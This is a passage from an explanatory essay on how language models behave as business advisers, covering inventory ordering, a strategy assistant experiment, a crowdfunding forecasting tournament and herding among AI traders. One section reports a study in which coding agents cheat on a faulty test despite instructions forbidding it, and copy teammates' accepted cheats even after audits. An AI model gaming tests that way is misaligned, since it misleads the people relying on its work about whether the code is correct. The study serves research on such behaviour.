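| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

People's orders stayed too close to the average demand of about 150, a well-known bias, but they ordered 43 fewer items when the cost rose. GPT-4 and GPT-4o ordered only about 7 fewer, and LLaMA-8B ordered more. GPT-4 came slightly closer to the best order than people did when the item was cheap, but its error was 70% larger than theirs when the item was expensive. For the expensive item, GPT-4's average order of 175 would lose roughly 85 francs a round, while the people's average order would earn about 45 and the best order about 115.

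GPT-4o once ordered 230 items when the best order was 75, and its stated reason was to "balance profit maximization with inventory risk minimization". "Balance" was a dominant word in the models' explanations. The models seem to have favored balance here much as they favored hybrid plans in the trendslop experiment, although this problem had an exact answer and a compromise cost money.

The models also reacted strongly to the latest demand, even though it did not help predict demand in the next round. After the largest misses, people left their order unchanged 59% to 72% of the time, depending on which cost they had seen first. GPT-4o moved its order towards the last demand 83% to 100% of the time. If many shops used such a model and had the same busy week, they might all order too much for the next one.

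Giving the models the formula helped GPT-4o a lot. In a version with the formula and demand between 901 and 1,200, its average orders were within about one item of the best ones. GPT-4 sometimes calculated the right order and then changed it, though its average was within about 13 items. Liu and colleagues blame the models' designs, but comparing three models that differ in many ways can't establish that. All three models are old, and a current model that works through the calculation would probably order correctly, but strategy has no such formula to put in the prompt.

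### A system built for strategy

Each model in the battery simulation ran the company alone. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) criticises strategy benchmarks for leaving out the hierarchy of a real company, where people have different roles and information. A company could imitate part of that hierarchy by giving several language-model agents separate jobs.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) introduces Aristotle, a system whose full version has ten specialised assistants that help a manager define a problem, explain why a plan should work, and test the assumptions behind it. For an experiment in December 2024, the researchers cut it to three assistants. One directed each request to the right place, one proposed theories, and one coached the user.

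The researchers asked 976 managers to plan a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each manager watched a short video about theory-based strategy and wrote a first plan alone. About a third then revised their plans alone, a third with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, and a third with Aristotle, which also ran on GPT-4o. Two experts rated the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which group had written them. The table shows how much more each AI group's results rose than those of the managers who worked alone.

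| Managers | Quality with GPT-4o | Quality with Aristotle | Own estimate of success with GPT-4o | Own estimate of success with Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 976 | +0.26 | −0.03 | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 184 with at least ten years' management experience | +0.20 | +0.42 | +0.8 points | +4.0 points |
| 113 with PhDs | +0.55 | +0.16 | +4.7 points | +8.4 points |

On average, the ordinary chat window improved the plans, but Aristotle, the specialised system, did not. Aristotle still made managers more optimistic, especially those with PhDs. PhDs who used it raised their estimate of success by 8.4 percentage points more than PhDs who worked alone, but their plans were not clearly better.

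Experienced managers wrote better plans with Aristotle, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The standard error was 0.21, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.8 points. The researchers also examined several groups and outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. These managers' confidence rose by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, although Camuffo and colleagues say that they improved "without confidence inflation". The rise may be reasonable if the plans really were better.

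The experiment measured quality and confidence, but not how similar the plans were. Aristotle could have made the plans more varied by asking managers to explain their own reasoning, or more similar by leading everyone through the same steps with the same model. Across both AI groups, 39% of managers asked only one question, and their most common request was for the AI to do the whole task.

Every manager wrote a plan and then revised it with Aristotle, with GPT-4o or alone, so the researchers already have the data to test whether Aristotle's extra structure made the plans more alike. They could count the distinct ideas in each group's first and second plans and check whether the number fell further with Aristotle than with GPT-4o. The managers who revised alone would show how much the ideas converge without AI.

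## Forecasting which new ventures will raise money

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) held a tournament in which models and people forecast which real crowdfunding projects would raise the most money, before the results were known. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the best forecasters, although both did worse than the average MBA student at running the simulated battery company. The tournament's results make it possible to check whether advisers who agreed with one another were also right, which the trendslop experiment did not allow.

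### Thirty live projects

The researchers used 30 American technology projects from Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money to help bring products to market. Each project had a fundraising goal of at least $10,000 and had launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected the forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before anyone knew the final totals.

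GPT-5 summarized each project page in about 500 words. The summaries left out the product's name, the fundraising goal and the money raised so far. Every forecaster read the same summaries.

Nineteen models, counting different versions and settings, judged the projects in pairs. For each pair, a model wrote an analysis of about 300 words and then named the project it expected to raise more. The 30 projects made 435 pairs, and each model judged every pair in both orders, for 870 comparisons per model. Reversing the order limited the effect of any preference for the first option. The projects' wins determined their places in each model's ranking.

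The 346 managers came from an online research panel and did the same task, but each judged only three pairs. The researchers combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors, who were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme, each ranked all 30 projects on paper. They worked on camera, without AI or search engines.

The comparison between models and people was not quite even, because a model's ranking came from 870 separate decisions, while each investor sorted the projects directly. The managers' consent form also described accuracy as closeness to "the collective wisdom of the crowd", which may have led some managers to guess what other people would choose.

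### How rank correlation works

Suppose four projects raise very different sums, and two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each put one pair in the wrong order.

| Project | Money raised | Actual rank | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | $400,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lamp | $20,000 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| App | $500 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Bottle opener | $100 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of *n* items:

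correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Ana ranks two projects one place off, so her squared differences add up to 2 and her score is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. Ben also scores 0.8. A perfect forecast scores 1, an exactly reversed one scores −1, and random guesses average 0.

The same formula measures agreement between forecasters. Ana's and Ben's rankings differ by one place for each of the four projects, so their agreement is 1 − 24 ÷ 60 = 0.6.

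The formula ignores how much money is involved. Someone who backed only Ana's favourite would have missed the robot, while Ben's mistake would have cost almost nothing.

### The best models and the best people

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
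| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The average model scored 0.51, but some scored below the second-best investor, who scored 0.36. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.35, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.34, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.31, and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.25 with its reasoning turned off.

With 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be luck. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the managers was too large to be easily explained by luck, but the gap between Gemini and the best investor was less certain (*p* = 0.063). Comparing the best of 19 models with the best of three people also favours the models, because a larger group is more likely to include an unusually good or lucky forecaster.

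### Agreement with and without accuracy

Apart from the small Nano model, the versions of GPT-5 agreed with one another at 0.80 to 0.97, and all of them forecast well. The investors agreed with one another much less and forecast worse. Much of their disagreement was probably noise. The worst investor's ranking, for example, was about as accurate as a shuffled list.

However, some of the least accurate models agreed just as closely. If two forecasters had nothing in common except that each was partly right, their agreement should be roughly the product of their accuracy scores. The table compares that figure with the models' actual agreement.

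| Pair | Accuracy of each | Agreement expected from accuracy alone | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of GPT-5, except Nano | 0.67 to 0.71 | About 0.5 | 0.80 to 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.35 and 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast without reasoning | 0.31 and 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Grok 4 Fast without reasoning and the managers | 0.25 and 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
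| Worst and second-best investors | 0.04 and 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Agreement above the expected figure is not necessarily a fault. Two excellent forecasters who read the same summaries would rank the ventures almost identically, and both would be wrong about a product whose main flaw its summary left out. This could explain why the GPT-5 versions were so alike, but it is a poor explanation for the two Claude models, because other models did much better with the same summaries.

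Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok agreed closely, but their agreement was very weak evidence of which projects would raise money.

The managers' ranking was also much closer to Grok's than to the results. Perhaps both gave high ranks to ventures with the same kinds of description. Some managers may also have used AI undetected, although the researchers excluded those they caught.

For *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues collected about 3,000 expert scores for 300 patent-based product ideas. The experts often disagreed on exact scores but agreed more on which ideas to select. Models given one expert's judgments predicted that expert better than models given everyone's pooled judgments, which would be unlikely if the differences between experts were random. The experts therefore seem to have had consistent views of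 their own, though those views were not necessarily correct.

### Physical products and apps

The models may have agreed partly because they all used the same helpful clue, a project's category. Csaszar and colleagues published the category and final total of every project. The eight that raised the most were all physical products, and nine of the 13 apps raised less than $1,000.

Ranking the projects by category alone, with the 13 physical products tied for first and the 17 apps, websites and other software projects tied for last, would have given a correlation of about 0.63 with the results. This would have beaten 14 of the 19 models and every human forecaster. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, but this one would also have had a correlation of about 0.58 on a second set of projects that the researchers tested later.

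If models all favored physical products, their Kickstarter forecasts would be similar and fairly accurate, even if they reflected little else about the ventures. The same preference would make forecasts worse in a market where software does better. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably used more than the category, because it put 79% of pairs in the right order. Always picking the physical product, and tossing a coin when both projects were of the same kind, would get about 69% right.

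Scoring the forecasters only on pairs of ventures from the same category would separate the two explanations. A model that could tell a successful gadget from an unsuccessful one would still do well, but one that relied only on the category would do no better than chance.

### Why combining forecasts rarely helped

Combining forecasts works best when the forecasters are about equally good and make different mistakes. The researchers combined forecasts by putting each forecaster's wins on a common scale and adding them up. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini together scored 0.77, which is 0.03 higher than Gemini alone, but with so few projects that gain could easily be due to chance. The three best models together scored about 0.69, and all the models together also scored lower than Gemini alone. The weaker models shared many mistakes, so adding more of them gave those mistakes more weight.

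Asking one model repeatedly did not help much either. When the researchers ran four models ten times each on the second set of projects, three improved slightly, while the small Llama model fell from 0.46 to 0.30. Ten runs that correlate at 0.9 contain about as much information as 1.1 independent forecasts.

But nobody knew in October 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro would come first. A manager who picked one of the 19 models at random could expect a score of about 0.51, and combining several models might well have been safer. The models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, were available in advance. Models with higher scores on it tended to forecast better, but those scores explained only about a third of the differences between models.

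The score of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell to 0.67 when the researchers combined it with the best investor. "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases," Csaszar said in the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026).

That is too broad, because a person helped in several of the other published pairs. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48 and the best investor 0.45, but together they scored 0.61. Grok 4 improved from 0.53 to 0.60 with the same investor. These gains may also be chance, but they would be expected if the investor was fairly accurate and made different mistakes from the models. The worst investor also differed from the models but had almost no accuracy, and adding that investor's forecasts to Gemini's lowered the score to 0.47.

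### How the managers found the winners

The managers' combined ranking was barely better than chance, yet their top five projects raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most. The best investor's top five raised only 50% as much.

Two projects, a modular vacuum cleaner and a ring for controlling a computer, together raised about $911,000, or 78% of the top five's total. Any five choices that left out either one could have captured at most about two thirds of that total, so the managers must have picked both. Five projects drawn at random would include both only 2.3% of the time.

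The managers' mistakes were mostly about projects that raised little, like Ben's about the app and the bottle opener. The best investor ordered more pairs correctly but left at least one of the two winners out of the top five. The managers' ranking would have been more useful to someone choosing a few ventures to back.

Eleven of the models also captured at least 83%, so they too had found both winners. Their agreement was correct, but it concerns only two products, which may have been unusually easy to spot. Such agreement is also less valuable to investors who have to compete for a share of the same company.

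### A second set of projects

The researchers repeated the test with 26 new projects, this time without human forecasters. The task was harder because the two projects' totals were within $100 of each other in 15% of pairs, compared with 5% in the first set.

GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting came first with 0.69, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to about 0.65. The two agreed at 0.94, so a user who paid for both would have received nearly the same forecast from each. GPT-5 Mini dropped from 0.71 to 0.49. The models' rankings in the two tests correlated at 0.54, which suggests real differences in ability but makes any exact ranking unreliable.

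Both tests covered a few weeks of fundraising. A project can attract pledges and then fail to deliver its product or make a profit, and a company that raises little may later succeed. Pledges also depend on advertising and the project page's appearance, neither of which the summaries included.

Forecasting is also easier than choosing a strategy in one respect. A model's forecast didn't affect how much people pledged to the vacuum cleaner, but if rival grocers all follow the same advice, they change the market they compete in. Csaszar and colleagues say researchers still need to test forecasts in settings where competitors react.

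### Scoring models against experts

Most business decisions produce no result within weeks, so researchers often check whether a model agrees with experts instead. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, used 138 business plans from a start-up competition. Three to five venture capitalists and other investors had scored each plan on ten qualities. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the same scoring guide, ran it three times and averaged the scores.

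The model's overall scores correlated with the investors' at 0.52. The correlation was highest for financial plans, at 0.57, and lowest for innovation, at 0.21. If investors used a similar model to choose which plans to read first, its scores might differ most from their own on the plans with the newest ideas.

In a preprint of the article, Csaszar and colleagues also report that the model agreed with the investors more (0.51) than individual investors agreed with one another (0.25). This makes the model look better than it was, because the first figure compares averages, which are less noisy than the single opinions compared in the second. If individual investors agree at 0.25, the averages of two separate panels of four should agree at about 0.57, slightly above the model's 0.51.

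In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) compared how language models and experts evaluated two sets of 60 business models, or plans for how a company will make money. AI wrote the first set, and people entered the second in a competition. The language models compared the plans in pairs while playing roles such as founder or investor.

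Single answers were unreliable because a model's choice between two plans could change with their order. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, GPT-4 Turbo made the same choice after the plans swapped places in up to 80.9% of cases. With one prompt, GPT-3.5 did so in only 29.9%. Random choices would match 50% of the time, so GPT-3.5 was mostly choosing by position.

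Combining many answers from different models, roles and prompts brought the rankings closer to the experts', with a rank correlation of 0.46 for the first set and 0.72 for the second. Combining may have helped more here than in the Kickstarter tournament because the individual answers were so erratic. The target was also different, because here the answers were compared with experts' rankings. Averages of many models and averages of many experts both tend towards conventional opinion, so the two can move closer together without either becoming more accurate.

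Neither study recorded how the businesses performed, so neither can show whether the models or the experts were right. Let *a* be the experts' accuracy and *r* their agreement with a model. The model's accuracy can then be anywhere between

*ar* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *r*²)) and *ar* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *r*²))

Suppose the experts were as accurate as the best Kickstarter investor, at 0.45, and a model agreed with them at 0.52. The model's accuracy could be anywhere from −0.53 to almost 1, because it might share the experts' insights without their mistakes, or only their mistakes.

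The Kickstarter tournament contains an example of the second problem. If the researchers had scored models by their agreement with the 346 managers, Grok 4 Fast without reasoning would have received a high score of 0.73, but its actual accuracy was 0.25, the lowest of the 19 models.

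## A trading experiment on herding, with finance professionals and with AI agents

The forecasters in the Kickstarter tournament worked separately, so they could not copy one another. But advisers often hear other opinions before giving their own, which makes it hard to tell whether those who speak later have their own reasons. Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem in a laboratory market by giving each trader a private clue about an asset's value. The researchers could then see when a trader ignored the clue and followed the crowd.

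Two Federal Reserve researchers later repeated the experiment with language models, which never followed the crowd under the standard instructions. But in other settings, AI agents readily copy one another.

### How two mistakes can mislead a crowd

Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or nothing, and people decide in turn whether to buy or sell it at a fixed price of 50. Each person has a private signal that is right two times in three. Everyone can see what earlier people did, but not their signals.

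The first two people get "buy" signals and buy. A "buy" signal is twice as likely if the share is worth 100 as if it is worthless, so the two purchases raise the odds that it is worth 100 to 2 × 2 = 4 to 1. The third person gets a "sell" signal, which halves the odds to 2 to 1. The share still has a two-in-three chance of being worth 100, so the third person should buy.

The fourth person can work out that the third would have bought with either signal, so they learn nothing from that purchase. The fourth should therefore buy too, and so should everyone after them. In this way, a thousand people could buy because of two signals, which is called an information cascade. Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published the best-known models of cascades in 1992.

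If the share is worthless, the chance that the first two signals are both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The total risk of a wrong cascade is higher because, when the first two people disagree, their signals cancel out and the next two people start afresh. Two right signals in a row are four times as likely as two wrong ones (4/9 versus 1/9), so the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer one time in five.

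Following the crowd is still sensible for each person, because their own signal is wrong one time in three. But if 100 people had voted in secret, each using only their own signal, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

### Why a moving price should prevent cascades

In a real market, the price would rise as people bought. Suppose a dealer resets it after every trade to the share's average value given all the trades so far. The price is 67 after one purchase and 80 after two. If the third person has a "sell" signal, the share is worth 67 to them on average, less than the price of 80, so they should sell. If they have a "buy" signal, it is worth 89 on average, so they should buy.

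The price already reflects what the first two people knew, so the third can profit only from the new signal. Each trade then adds information to the market, and no cascade starts.

Strategy advice has no such price, so recommending differentiation costs the third consultant no more than it cost the first. A market position does become less profitable as more rivals choose it, but a grocer may discover this only after refitting its stores.

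A price can also move too slowly to prevent a cascade. If the dealer thinks most buyers know nothing, two purchases will hardly raise the price, and a trader who knows the buyers were well informed can profit by copying them.

### Thirty-two professionals in London

Cipriani and Guarino recruited 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London and divided them into groups of eight. The participants traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. A white signal pointed to 100 and a blue one to 0, and each was right 70% of the time.

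Before every trade, all eight participants stated what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one. A computer then chose one of them to trade and showed that person the signal, while the others saw only the trade.

This method shows herding directly. Someone who would buy with either signal is ignoring the signal. They are herding if most earlier trades were purchases, and trading against the crowd if most were sales.

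The researchers ran the market with two kinds of price. The *responsive* price fully reflected every trade, so herding never paid. The dealer who set the *slow* price assumed that only about 14% of trades came from people with information, while the traders knew that the true share was 95%. By the experiment's formulas, two purchases would raise the slow price from 50 to about 58, but a trader with a blue signal should value the asset at about 69, and so should ignore the signal and buy. Trading against the crowd never paid with either price.

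### Four models in the same market

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave closely matching instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played all eight traders in a group. Before each decision, an AI trader received the current price, the trades so far, and its own earlier decisions and reasons.

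The table shows how often traders followed their signals, herded or traded against the crowd. In most of the remaining decisions, they chose not to trade with one or both signals.

| Trader and type of price | Followed both signals | Herded | Traded against the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, responsive price | 46% | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, responsive price | 71% | 0% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responsive price | 37% | 0% | 18% |
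| Llama 3, responsive price | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Nova Pro, responsive price | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Professionals, slow price | 51% | 6% | 2% |
| Both Claude models and Llama 3, slow price | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova Pro, slow price | 89% | 0% | 0% |

The professionals' figures for herding and trading against the crowd are estimates. The original article grouped these decisions differently, so Hansen and Lee (2026) simulated 10,000 trading histories in a revised version of their paper to estimate the split. An earlier summary by Cipriani and Guarino (2008) reports that trading against the crowd disappeared with the slow price, whereas the simulation gives 2%.

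The professionals rarely herded either, so the models could improve on them by only a few percentage points. With the slow price, herding was the most profitable choice in about 40% of the professionals' decisions, but they herded in only about a tenth of those cases. They more often refused to trade, doing so in 12% of decisions with the responsive price and 17% with the slow one.

### Why the models ignored the crowd

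The models' written reasons suggest that most of them valued the asset using the signal alone and ignored the information in other people's trades. A white signal is right 70% of the time, so they valued the asset at 70 after a white signal and at 30 after a blue one.

In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 30 after a blue signal and chose to sell. An asset with that trading history was worth about 83 on average, even after a blue signal.

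This rule explains much of the table. The slow price would pass 70 only after six more purchases than sales, so it nearly always stayed between 30 and 70, where a trader using the rule buys after a white signal and sells after a blue one. The responsive price reaches 70 after one purchase and 84 after two. At 84, the asset looks too expensive even after a white signal, so the trader sells whatever the signal, against the crowd. At exactly 70, the trader has no reason to trade after a white signal, which would explain many of the decisions to trade after only one of the two signals.

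Hansen and Lee call a decision "rational" when the trader follows both signals. By that definition, 97% of the models' decisions were rational with the slow price, compared with 51% of the professionals'. But in more than a third of the models' decisions, herding would have been more profitable. Because the models ignored the crowd, they avoided its mistakes but also missed its useful information.

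Llama 3 fits this account less well. It rarely calculated a value from the signal alone, and with the slow price it mentioned the market trend or earlier trades in 31% of its explanations. It still followed its signal every time, so a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

The format may also have discouraged herding. Each prompt asked side by side what the model would do after a white signal and after a blue one, which makes the signal hard to overlook. The professionals used the same format, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but an adviser in a meeting gets no such reminder.

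### What different prompts changed

Hansen and Lee next added a line to the prompt whenever herding would pay, telling the model to follow the herd. With the slow price, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 then herded in 75% of their decisions, Claude 3.7 in 40%, and Nova Pro in none. Because the prompt told the models when to herd, this tested whether they would follow that advice, not whether they could recognise a good opportunity.

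The models' average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency. That probably exaggerates the benefit, because the formula for expected profit counts every purchase as new evidence, including later purchases in a cascade, which provide no new information because the buyers ignore their signals.

Most other changes had little effect. The models still almost never herded when the researchers told them to act like a person driven partly by greed and fear, or like an automated financial adviser. The same was true when the currency was worthless or worth £1 million a unit, and when the market ran for 20 trades instead of eight.

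The models behaved much as before when the researchers changed the signal colours to green for good news and red for bad. When the researchers swapped the two colours, the share of decisions that followed both signals fell from 99% to 51% with the slow price. Claude 3.5 bought on bad news and sold on good every time. Llama 3 often bought regardless of the signal, while Claude 3.7 was largely unaffected. Herding rose to about 9% of all the models' decisions.

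The instructions explained what each colour meant, so swapping the colours changed no relevant fact. If a model can mistake good news for bad because it is shown in red, it might also reject a sound low-cost strategy because "commoditisation" sounds unpleasant. All four models are now old, and Hansen and Lee suggest that better models than these, of which Claude 3.7 was the most advanced, may be less prone to this error.

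In *AI and Financial Stability*, a set of slides discussing the paper, Haoyang Liu asks whether the models had learned not to herd from the finance professionals who help AI companies produce training data. Nobody has tested this. Liu also notes that the human results date from before 2009, and professionals may behave differently now. The professionals in the experiment are very unlikely to have herded to protect their reputations, because they were paid for their own trades and had no clients to impress.

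### Popular products and random letters

Models do sometimes choose a popular option over one they can otherwise identify as better. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the best product, job candidate or research paper from a list. In the shopping task, the best product met every requirement and the others each missed one. The researchers then added a misleading cue to one of the inferior options. Some cues were about popularity, such as a claim that a product had sold more than 10,000 units in the past month. Others mentioned a flash sale or a famous brand.

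These cues made the recommendations less accurate. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Gemini often chose the inferior option, even though they could identify the best one without the cue. This finding covers many kinds of cue, so it doesn't show how much sales figures alone reduce accuracy.

Strong sales can be useful evidence when a shopper can't judge a product, but here the model could read that the popular product lacked something the shopper had asked for. Choosing it anyway is like a trader ignoring a private signal because others have bought.

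Agents also follow a majority when they have no other basis for choosing. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment in which agents saw a list of the other agents' choices, then chose between two opinions labelled with random letters. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents reached complete agreement, although nobody had told them to conform.

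According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reach agreement in groups of 1,000, but Llama 3 70B could do so only in groups of up to about 30. Neither model had herded under Hansen and Lee's standard instructions. The results don't conflict, because an agent choosing between random letters has no private information to give up. A model asked for strategy advice about an unnamed company is in a similar position, and might be easily swayed by others' recommendations.

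### Copying a teammate's cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied copying among agents that write software. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

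Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when also told in a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

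Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, cheating had reached 30% when honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. When Vaid used a different programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents copied the planted cheater.

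Only some of this was imitation. Vaid told some lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work. Among agents who weren't told this and had no teammates' work to copy, only 4 of 68 cheated. Agents could learn from the added sentence what would earn approval, much as advisers may learn what a client wants to hear. Those who saw a teammate's cheat could also learn how to pass the test.

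That may be why copying was so much more common here than in the trading experiment. The AI traders saw only that others had bought or sold and had to work out what they knew, while the programming agents saw complete solutions they could adapt. Strategy agents that share files would be more like the programming agents, since they could read earlier plans and see which ones the board had approved. Vaid tested only programming problems, so we don't know whether agents would copy an approved strategy when the facts of a new case went against it.

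### Acting alike without copying

Models can make the same choice without herding. In Hansen and Lee's market with the slow price, the two Claude models and Llama 3 followed their own signals every time, so they traded differently only when their signals differed.

Suppose eight such traders each receive a separate signal that is right 70% of the time. The chance that all eight are wrong is 0.3⁸, or about one in 15,000. If all eight receive the same signal, they always make the same trade, and the chance that all are wrong is 30%. Nobody has herded in either case. A default lean has the same effect as a shared signal.

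Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal, so their experiment could not detect this kind of sameness. They distinguish herding from the risk that many firms will use similar models, and leave that risk to other researchers. They also suggest that AI could make market reactions more varied because it relies on private information. That would be true only if the information differed between traders. Liu objects that almost everything AI systems know is public.

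Shared sources can make the problem worse. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song studies agents that look up information before acting and links herding to overlap in what they retrieve. Many researchers would call this correlated behaviour rather than herding if the agents never saw one another's decisions.

People who know that others used the same model should copy them less. *AI Information Cascades*, a theoretical study, argues that a run of identical choices is less persuasive when it may only repeat one AI forecast. In the earlier example, two purchases based on separate signals outweighed the third person's "sell" signal. If both buyers had relied on the same forecast, their purchases would count as one signal, and the odds that the share was good would be 2 to 1. The third person's "sell" signal would then make the odds even,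 leaving no reason to follow the others.

According to the same study, shared AI use can also speed up herding because it makes early choices more alike. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether people realise they share a source. A manager who sees three rivals move upmarket usually can't tell whether they studied their customers or asked the same model.

Evidence from real markets is still missing. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading, describes a simulation in which similar prompts made agents trade alike and a study in which models copied analysts' ratings from the prompt. Researchers can already measure herding across a whole market, but no study in the survey had done so for AI agents trading with real money.

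## Executives and consultants: imitation and management fashions

Companies in the same industry copied one another long before language models existed. How much sameness a model adds depends on how alike executives and consultants already are, and the evidence on that is mixed. Fashionable management techniques have spread through large companies with little visible effect on profits, but chief executives with similar educations differ widely in how they make decisions.

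### What executives say they want

Nobody seems to have given a group of executives the seven choices from the trendslop experiment, so there is no direct measure of whether executives favour differentiation or the long term as strongly as models do.

Surveys of executives use looser questions than a forced choice. In Oliver Wyman Forum's *CFOs are expanding their role to drive transformation* (2026), 64% of chief financial officers (CFOs) named some form of growth as their first priority, and 60% put managing costs in their top three. At least 24% therefore named both, which resembles the hybrid plans that models gave in free answers. But CFOs who can list three priorities are likely to combine the two, which a forced choice would prevent.

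A model can imitate executives' answers to some questions. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) told a model to play each public-company CFO who answered a survey by Duke University and the Federal Reserve between 2002 and 2025. Each prompt specified the company and the date. The model's forecasts matched the differences between real CFOs reasonably well, and the match improved when the researchers supplied more information. According to LeCompte (2026), in *AI-simulated CFO Sentiment*, the June version of the study used GPT-5.4 and covered 6,075 responses. The simulated CFOs' optimism averaged 56.6, compared with 60.1 for the real ones.

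Close averages don't show that the model captured how much CFOs differ, because a model that answered 56.6 for every company would have the same average. LeCompte also reports that the link between simulated and real optimism was more than six standard errors from zero. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the link could still be weak. In a simple regression with 6,075 responses, a correlation of about 0.08 would produce that result. The model's training data may also have included how each year turned out.

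Researchers could use the same method to compare real and simulated CFOs' strategy choices, rather than their optimism. They could ask both groups whether a retailer should cut prices or refit its stores, then see which group's answers depended more on the company.

### Pressure to look legitimate

DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), argued that managers who try to improve their organisations for sensible reasons end up making organisations in the same field more alike. They described three pressures that lead to this. *Coercive* pressure comes from anyone with power over the organisation, such as a bank that lends only to grocers with a plan to cut emissions. *Mimetic* pressure comes from uncertainty, as when a grocer that doesn't know what to do copies one that seems to know. *Normative* pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn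 the same ideas of good management.

Observing that companies become alike is easier than showing why. *What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000) reviews studies in which practical needs predicted early adoption of a new practice better than late adoption. The late adopters may have wanted to look respectable, but the studies mostly inferred this from the lack of a practical reason. Other studies found that practices spread between companies whose executives had social ties. Such ties don't establish the motive either, since a grocer who hears from a friend that a new warehouse saves money might copy it for prestige or for the savings.

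Two of the studies that Staw and Epstein describe measured approval directly. Deephouse found that Minnesota banks whose mix of assets was closer to the industry norm had more approval from regulators and more favourable press coverage. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell found that American hospitals got better accreditation ratings when they ran quality programmes the same way as other hospitals. But banks and hospitals have unusually strong reasons to conform because a regulator can close them, a penalty that a grocer doesn't face for ignoring the latest management technique.

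### Management fashions

A management fashion is a technique that managers believe, for a while, to be the most advanced way of running a company. In *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson (1996) argues that these fashions differ from fashions in clothes because they have to look useful as well as new. Shareholders and employees expect managers to use efficient methods and to keep improving them. It is often unclear which methods are efficient, so managers can meet this expectation by adopting ones that other people already believe in. The favoured methods also have to change, because a company that relied on the same technique for thirty years would not seem to be making progress.

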